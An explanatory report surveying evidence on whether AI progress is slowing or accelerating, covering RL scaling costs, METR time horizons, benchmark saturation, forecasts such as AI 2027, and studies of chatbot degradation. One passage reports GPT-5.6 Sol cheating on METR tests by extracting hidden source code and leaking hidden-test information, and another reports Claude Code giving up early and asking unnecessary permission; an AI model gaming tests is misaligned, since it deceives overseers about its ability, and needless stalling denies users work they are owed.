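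Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. A hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. Going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would therefore take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much. This fits the training curve for o3, which rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

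He then considers how much RL compute a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require. Each such jump took about 100 times more ordinary training compute. According to two earlier estimates, that is equivalent to 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. He doubles this to six tenfold increases for RL, so the same jump would require a million times more RL compute.

RL was still cheap at first, because developers started with so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of ordinary training, using ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times that cost. Once RL costs as much as ordinary training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concludes that "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence",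 and that longer thinking is the main thing developers can still buy.

In posts from October 2025, Ord attributed 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains on three benchmarks to models thinking for longer. His *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used one of METR's charts to estimate what agents cost per hour of work, counting the hours a human would need for the same tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is roughly what a human engineer costs in the same chart. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. Ord calls this moderate evidence. He had few models to compare, and the prices he used for OpenAI's models may have been too high.

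In early 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected a slight slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought RL could still grow about tenfold before it matched ordinary training, and a lot of new hardware was on its way.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) grants that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but argues that the resulting cost is temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by roughly a factor of three in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first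 do it would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so Ord was reading slopes from a few points on unlabelled charts. In another study, at much smaller scale, one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. A possibly stronger objection is that an exchange rate between RL and inference makes sense only for problems that the model can already solve sometimes. 80,000 Hours reports that several AI researchers objected to its podcast's emphasis on how inefficient RL is. They argued that older models failed at nearly all programming tasks longer than about ten minutes, however much inference they used, and that RL enabled later models to do tasks of several hours.

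### What a fixed ability costs

Prices can support either side, depending on which price one follows. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given score fell by five to ten times a year. The price of running the newest models rose by three to 18 times a year, because those models were bigger and reasoned for longer. The price of an individual task can fall much faster. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to pass the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and a year later it matched that result for $11 a question.

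| Source | What it costs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed benchmark score | Falls 5 to 10 times a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running the newest models | Rises 3 to 18 times a year |
| Epoch AI | 27% on FrontierMath | Fell about 3 times in eight months |
| 80,000 Hours | OpenAI's first passing result on ARC-AGI-1 | Fell about 400 times in a year |

These figures are consistent with one another. A research group can get last year's best results for a fraction of the price, but it may pay more than ever for this year's best. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a compute shortage will widen that gap, as frontier access becomes more expensive and everyday users move to smaller models that soon catch up.

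However, the price of a fixed benchmark score may fall faster than the price of a fixed level of ability. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, and Epoch AI concedes that models trained this way do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle.

The most important number for judging a slowdown is the rate of progress that would remain if spending stopped growing. Gundlach and co-authors estimate that better algorithms alone cut prices by a factor of about three each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their estimate for one set of science questions, which is 3.22 times a year with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. At the top of that range, algorithms become ten times more efficient in about 14 months, which could make up for much of the halt in spending growth. At the bottom, the same gain takes more than five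 years, and users would notice the slowdown.

### Counting nouns

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) look for a slowdown in the field's supply of ideas in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, taking the ten most prominent keywords from each abstract and calculating the keywords' Gini coefficient for each year. This measure of inequality is 0 when all keywords are equally common and close to 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Of 918,862 moves by researchers between subfields, 54% ended in AI.

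To follow ideas over time, they treat each noun as an idea. A noun counts as stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is new the first time this happens, and dead after three years in a row without it. They then fit a curve to the number of nouns still alive:

V(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The count V starts near n₀, grows fastest in year t₀ at a pace set by r, and levels off at n₀ + K, the field's "carrying capacity". After a certain year, the researchers multiply the curve by an exponentially shrinking term to capture how far the count falls below that ceiling. They report a modest fall after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and a severe one after the Transformer. They suggest that a breakthrough attracts researchers so strongly that other lines of work die out, which leaves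 less for the next breakthrough to build on.

Counting new nouns is a crude way to measure new ideas. "Attention", the name of the Transformer's central mechanism, was an ordinary word long before 2017, so the count would miss it. Lu and colleagues got similar results with noun phrases, which supports their finding, but phrases also measure vocabulary rather than originality. Their count bends downwards after 2022, though they say those years are too few for a firm conclusion. The latest years are also the least reliable, because whether a noun counts as stable depends on the following year's papers.

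Even a perfect count of ideas would not measure how fast models improve, and the analysis includes no model scores. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that the study isn't evidence that models are improving more slowly or that Transformers have hit a technical ceiling, and that its data leave out much unpublished industrial research. The narrowing also began in 2017, and language models have since gone from producing short snippets of plausible text to working as agents. Any shortage of ideas didn't hold models back in the period the study covers, but it could matter a great deal later if the present approach stops producing gains and researchers need a different one.

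### The slower forecasts and their record

Forecasts of when AI will reach some high level are hard to use as a guide to its pace, because they depend so much on the level chosen. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The 80,000 Hours podcast reports that this forecast moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the course of 2025. By July 2026, Metaculus listed it as October 2032. The podcast also reports that Marcus and LeCun expect AI that could replicate a human worker in around ten years, though they once expected it to take decades, if it came at all. For a third milestone, fully automated AI research, the podcast's host said that 2029 or 2030 begins to feel plausible.

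These dates don't show whether a forecaster thinks progress is slowing. Someone may expect no AI worker before 2036 because the job is hard, and still think that progress will be as fast next year as this year. Marcus and LeCun, two of the best-known sceptics, have also brought their own dates forward.

80,000 Hours describes a study of predictions that people with fairly short timelines made at the start of 2025. On average, they were about right on tests of AI ability, but their big mistake was underestimating revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30 billion. This bears on the argument about spending, which assumes that training compute will slump after 2028 because AI won't have earned enough by then to pay for more.

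Sceptical forecasts are harder to score because many name no date, though Ord's does. Epoch AI's finding in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures counts against even a slight slowdown in 2026. But Ord had warned that benchmarks that ignore cost might barely show the problem, and his main prediction is for 2027 onwards. A fairer test would be the chart he has urged METR to make, which would plot each agent's hourly cost against its release date.

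## The case that progress is continuing and speeding up

People who think AI progress is speeding up argue mainly from measurements, which show fairly clearly that it sped up in 2024. The evidence that it has sped up again since then is much weaker. If progress has simply continued at the faster rate it reached in 2024, that would count against predictions of a plateau, but it would not support predictions that each year's gain will be larger than the last.

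### Predicting scores the curve has not seen

Epoch AI's test of April 2026, which found faster progress on three measures out of four, compares how well different curves predict results that the analysts held back. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of scores on WeirdML. The analysts fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line,

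y = a + bt

where y is the score and t is time, so that every year brings the same gain, b. Most of the others could bend upwards. The most extreme was a hyperbola,

y = a + b / (t₀ − t)

which heads to infinity as the date approaches t₀. Another candidate was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

A flexible curve can match past scores closely just by fitting the noise. The analysts therefore gave each curve only the early data, up to June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far its predictions missed the results of the next six months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the test. To calculate the error, they squared the misses, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large misses more weight. For example, misses of 1 point and 7 points give an error of 5, while a plain average would give 4.

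Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the test can't determine a growth rate.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best, which means steady progress. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at those conditions. That would fit Marcus's claim that much of the recent advance comes from tools. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in pace.

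The result held when the analysts counted only record-setting models, when they counted only the main numbered releases, and when they filled in daily values between releases. The last check matters because companies that release models more often can appear to be progressing faster. However, the three measures that sped up are not independent. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that advanced mathematics drives much of the recent movement in the ECI, which would make the ECI overlap with the mathematics index. Reasoning models also arrived together with heavier use of reinforcement learning and inference compute, and Ord expects the returns from both to shrink. A break in the trend in 2024 therefore can't show that the faster pace will last into 2027.

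### Faster since 2024, steady since then

| Record-setting model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

An Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis dates the faster ECI trend to the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without a reasoning stage. The last score in the table comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the other rows come from the later analysis.

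Part of the contrast comes from slow progress in 2023. The record moved by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so any comparison that includes that year starts from a slow pace. But the rate since 2024 is high even without that comparison.

The pace also looks constant. The record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025, or about 15 points a year. The rate was also about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, and about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. That difference is too small to show further acceleration, because the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166. A month or two of releases is also too short a period to measure the pace. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came out in July 2026 with slightly lower scores than Fable 5, which might have looked like a stall until Astra came out in September.

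The case for a second acceleration comes mostly from Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index. Todd notes that Claude Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on that version. He favors two explanations, that this single data point was high by chance and that Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusual amount that it can't keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it is a much larger model.

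In November 2026, METR used the same company index to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks progress is accelerating, but he grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to settle the question.

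Todd also looks at revenue, which he considers harder to game than a benchmark. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eight times in early 2026. Much of that acceleration could come from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has been growing about ten times a year and OpenAI three to four times. If OpenAI grows 3.5 times a year, the two companies' combined revenue grows about four times a year when Anthropic has 10% of it and nearly seven times when Anthropic has half, even though neither company has sped up.

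In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale on which one unit is always the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. A claim that progress is accelerating requires such a scale. The ECI's units come from a formula, and stretching the upper end of the scale could turn its straight line into a curve that bends upward.

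This weakens every claim about rates, including the claim that progress is slowing, but it doesn't change the order of the models. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in December 2024 and GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason before answering, two months later. o1 scored 142.7 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. Stretching the scale would not put GPT-4.5 ahead, so reasoning models did pull ahead of models that don't reason first. Whether their lead amounts to a doubling of speed depends on the units.

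### What the doubling times measure

METR's time horizon has more natural units, since an hour of skilled work means something outside the test. The tasks come from three collections, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as machine-learning research engineering (RE-Bench), challenging software work (HCAST) and short computer operations (SWAA). To find the trend, METR fits a straight line through the logarithms of the models' horizons, plotted by release date. The slope gives the doubling time. If the horizon rises from h₁ to h₂ over T days, the doubling time is

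d = T / log₂(h₂ / h₁)

In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, at 320 minutes. That is a doubling time of 113 days. The doubling time is 188 days if measured from GPT-5, which had a horizon of 214 minutes and came out 109 days before Opus 4.5. Because the result depends heavily on the starting model, METR uses a line through many models.

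The estimated growth rate also depends on how far back the trend line starts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, it calculated the trend over several periods. All figures in this table are for a 50% success rate, and the last column converts the doubling times on the new tasks into yearly growth.

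| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

People also quote a doubling time of "about four months", but this sometimes refers to METR's 80% horizon rather than its 50% horizon. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, or growth of about seven times a year.

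The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later on both sets of tasks, but the size of the acceleration depends on which set METR uses. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, although most of the models are the same. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day figure, which is the least reliable.

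METR's March 2026 correction changes little here, because a 20% cut in a model's horizon is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the fastest of these rates.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. If METR's testers were twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would be worse, because it would change the trend itself. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The argument about acceleration concerns the recent part of the trend, which depends on those estimates.

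### Off the end of the chart

METR needs tasks that a model fails to estimate the model's time horizon, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, Opus 4.6 would be no better than Opus 4.5, which METR put at a little over five hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artifact. Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", and METR had only five tasks that long.

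METR also ran into cheating with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out, instead of solving the problem. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted such runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

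METR doesn't consider any of these figures a reliable measure of what Sol can do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR still believed the model was not far above the existing frontier. Sol's ECI score of 161.1, just below Claude Fable 5's, is consistent with that view. Citing 270 hours as evidence of a leap is therefore almost certainly wrong. This problem affects the earlier part of the trend less, because Sol's detected rate of cheating was the highest METR had seen in a public model on its standard harness. But estimating a horizon for any later model will require deciding how to treat cheating, and that decision may affect the size of the estimate.

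METR has since changed what it tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A broader update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. The newest evidence therefore supports continued fast progress on work that software can check, but gives much less reason to expect the same pace elsewhere.

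### Hard tests that fell

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

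The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original Tier 4 in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43. Faulty answer keys could have lowered the early scores, but correcting for them barely reduces the 14-month gain. If 42% of the original 50 problems were faulty, 29 were good, and a model that solved two or three would have solved at most about 10% of the good ones. Because the test changed, 97.6% cannot be treated as the end of a smooth trend, and a score that high leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

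Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which the player has to work out what to do, and people can solve all of them. The best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on another harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

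The 37-point difference between 62.7% and 99.9% is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra, but it came from the harness, since the model and the date were the same. A chart that runs from 0.5% to 99.9% would therefore overstate how much the model improved. The foundation uses 62.7% for comparisons, and a rise from under 1% to that level in six months is still remarkable. The higher score may matter more to someone who only wants the task done, however, because a laboratory can use the best harness it can get.

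Record scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, are less reliable. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The Decoder covers the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are therefore faulty, so a perfect programmer could plausibly score only 84%. Scores above that may partly reflect memory or luck with a faulty test. The earlier rise from low scores is less affected, though exposure to the problems in training could have inflated some of it.

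Contamination can't explain the whole pattern, because METR's horizon, the ECI and the newer tests rose together, and ARC-AGI-3 had existed for only six months when Astra took it. Some tests are still hard for AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience, and found that current systems struggle with it. Learning from experience matters in research, where people spend months getting better at a particular problem.

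### How AI 2027 has done so far

The best-known forecast of continued acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, which speeds up progress, and systems far more capable than people arrive around the end of 2027. The group made enough numerical predictions along the way for others to check the forecast against events.

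Early checks of the *AI 2027* scenario were unfavourable. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, commenters on the forum LessWrong compared it with the scenario in a thread begun by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. One noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, and that the best model had about 75%. However, the faulty tests that OpenAI later found in the benchmark may have put 85% out of reach.

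The scenario was more clearly wrong about time horizons. Another commenter read its fastest curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5's was 25 minutes. By Todd's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about an hour in February 2026, so the curve was too high by at least a factor of four.

The AI Futures Project still expects fast progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. Todd reports that the group's default model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median settings, put the start of a rapid takeoff about two years after spring 2026. Todd himself thought something like AGI would probably arrive in three to four years if existing trends simply continued, and in one to two if they accelerated. By November, Mowshowitz judged that METR's findings at Anthropic put events several months ahead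 of *AI 2027*. He was assessing the pace of AI research inside one company, while the commenters had assessed scores on particular tests, so events can be ahead of the scenario on one measure and behind it on the other.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts like these do not match real work. Companies now publish data on how their staff use AI, and the tasks that agents can handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

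OpenAI's own figures look much better at first sight. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Both readings can be right. METR's formula, fitted to those four numbers, gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The same fit gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These estimates are very rough, because each month's curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But if they are even roughly correct, OpenAI's agents became much more likely to finish a long task, while the length of task they could finish dependably, which is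 what *AI 2027*'s four-hour prediction was about, hardly grew.

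## Whether the service changed or its users' standards did

When a chatbot seems to have got worse, its provider may have changed it, or the person using it may have started to expect more. Both have happened since 2023, sometimes in the same months. A disappointing answer fits either explanation, so telling them apart requires a record of what the service did at two dates, or of how people judged a service that stayed the same.

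### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, the researchers asked each model whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. The March model was right 97.6% of the time and the June model 2.4%, as Scientific American reported. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save computing power, and the paper seemed to confirm this suspicion, though OpenAI denied it.

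Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would therefore score 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%, regardless of mathematical ability. They repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30 so that the last digit wouldn't give the answer away. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In most cases the models listed the divisors to try, then gave an answer without dividing.

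Lingjiao Chen and her co-authors then added 500 composite numbers of their own. The revised paper gives these results for GPT-4:

| Numbers tested | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

A model would get the June score by answering "composite" almost every time. A very simple rule could produce the March score of 84%, although that score looks more like real ability. The new composites were a random sample of those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of such numbers end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. This match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the rule, but the rule would explain why it did so much worse on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, which didn't end in those digits.

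The revised paper also includes a test without yes-or-no answers. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, and GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. When it was told to think step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, its accuracy rose slightly, from 27% to 32%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it no longer wrote out its steps when told to, and its average reply shrank from over 2,000 characters to 10.

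Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour fits this well. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. They regularly do cheaper fine-tuning, which changes how the model responds to a given prompt. The June version may well have kept the ability to count happy numbers, but the usual way of prompting it no longer worked.

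The paper's code test had a similar problem. The researchers gave GPT-4 50 easy exercises from LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically, and asked for code only. The share of answers that passed fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. A laboratory that fed the model's code straight into other software would still have seen most of it fail until someone removed the marks.

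The study therefore shows that a service can change a great deal in three months while keeping its name, but not that GPT-4 lost ability. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker and thought it more likely that people were noticing flaws as the novelty wore off. He still objected that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months. Narayanan and Kapoor shared that concern. OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months, so a researcher might be unable to repeat an analysis within the same year.

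### Faults that companies have confirmed

In August 2025, users began to complain about Claude's answers, and this time the company confirmed that they were right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that serve its models. The most widespread fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers made the fault much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

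Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people kept getting poor answers while others noticed nothing. Their conflicting reports made the fault harder to find.

| Service | What went wrong | When | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 to mid-September 2025 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
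| Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Stray words or characters appeared, such as Thai in an English answer | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Not published |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 | A bug sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Late August to September 4 (Haiku) or 12 (Opus), 2025 | Not published |
| Claude Code | Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Most users, who kept the default |
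| Claude Code | Earlier reasoning deleted after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Not published |
| Claude Code | Strict limits on message length | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Not published |

In both years, Anthropic found the faults through user complaints after its own tests had missed them. The company admits that in 2025 it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from a single mistake, so a fault may barely affect a test score. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, especially those users hadn't submitted as feedback.

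The 2026 bug that deleted Claude's reasoning got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic says it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load, and none of the 2025 faults contradicts that. But on March 4, 2026, it deliberately switched Claude Code to medium effort, which its tests had shown to be slightly less intelligent and much faster. It did this because long waits had made the program appear frozen. Anthropic explained the change inside the product and later called it the wrong tradeoff. Users who thought Anthropic had deliberately lowered the quality were therefore partly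 right, though there is no evidence for the motive they suspected.

One customer measured the decline before Anthropic explained it. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions and counted the times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day, which fits the change of March 4. However, she dated the decline to around February, before any fault that Anthropic has confirmed. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that a February change hid the model's reasoning from the screen but did not affect the reasoning itself.

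A similar investigation at OpenAI found fewer problems and no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind the coding agent Codex looked into complaints that followed the launch of a new model in September 2025. The team moved all OpenAI staff onto the same setup as the public, switched off more than 60 experimental settings and tested each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, and a bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also begun to connect more outside tools, and in the team's tests Codex did better with simpler setups.

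Codex had a more definite fault the following spring. According to AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex acknowledged in a social-media post on May 15, 2026, that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex over the previous 48 hours. The next day he said they were fixed.

Companies write these accounts about themselves and decide which faults to publish. The accounts prove that services sometimes get worse, but they can't show how often.

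### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Evidence that users' standards have risen comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before the site reveals the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

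The researchers used only votes in which neither model could have changed. Some of the models were dated versions that companies promise not to alter, and others had published parameters that anyone can download. They left out names such as "gemini-pro", which a company can attach to a new model at any time.

Their reasoning starts from a simple description of a vote. If q₁ and q₂ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept, the voter chooses "both are bad" when

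max(q₁, q₂) < r

With the same two models, the share of such votes can rise because r has gone up or because voters look more closely and notice more flaws. The researchers count both as becoming pickier. The share could also rise for an outside reason, such as harder prompts. To measure the change, they compared each pair of models only with itself:

share of "both are bad" votes = a + b × months

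Each pair has its own starting level a, and b is the average monthly change across pairs. The estimate of b was 1.71 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.18, when the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Most of the work went into ruling out other causes. The table gives the monthly rise that remained under some of their checks.

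| Possible cause | Check | Monthly rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjust for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies run the models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Changes in how companies run the models | Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
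| Changes to the website | Compare votes only between updates of the page | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Same voter, same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |

Among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model won about as often in August 2024 as in January. Its share of wins should have fallen if voters had become careless, or if the stronger model in a pair had deteriorated while the weaker one hadn't. The share was less steady in 2023, when it dropped by as much as 9.4 points before partly recovering, but 92% of the votes date from 2024.

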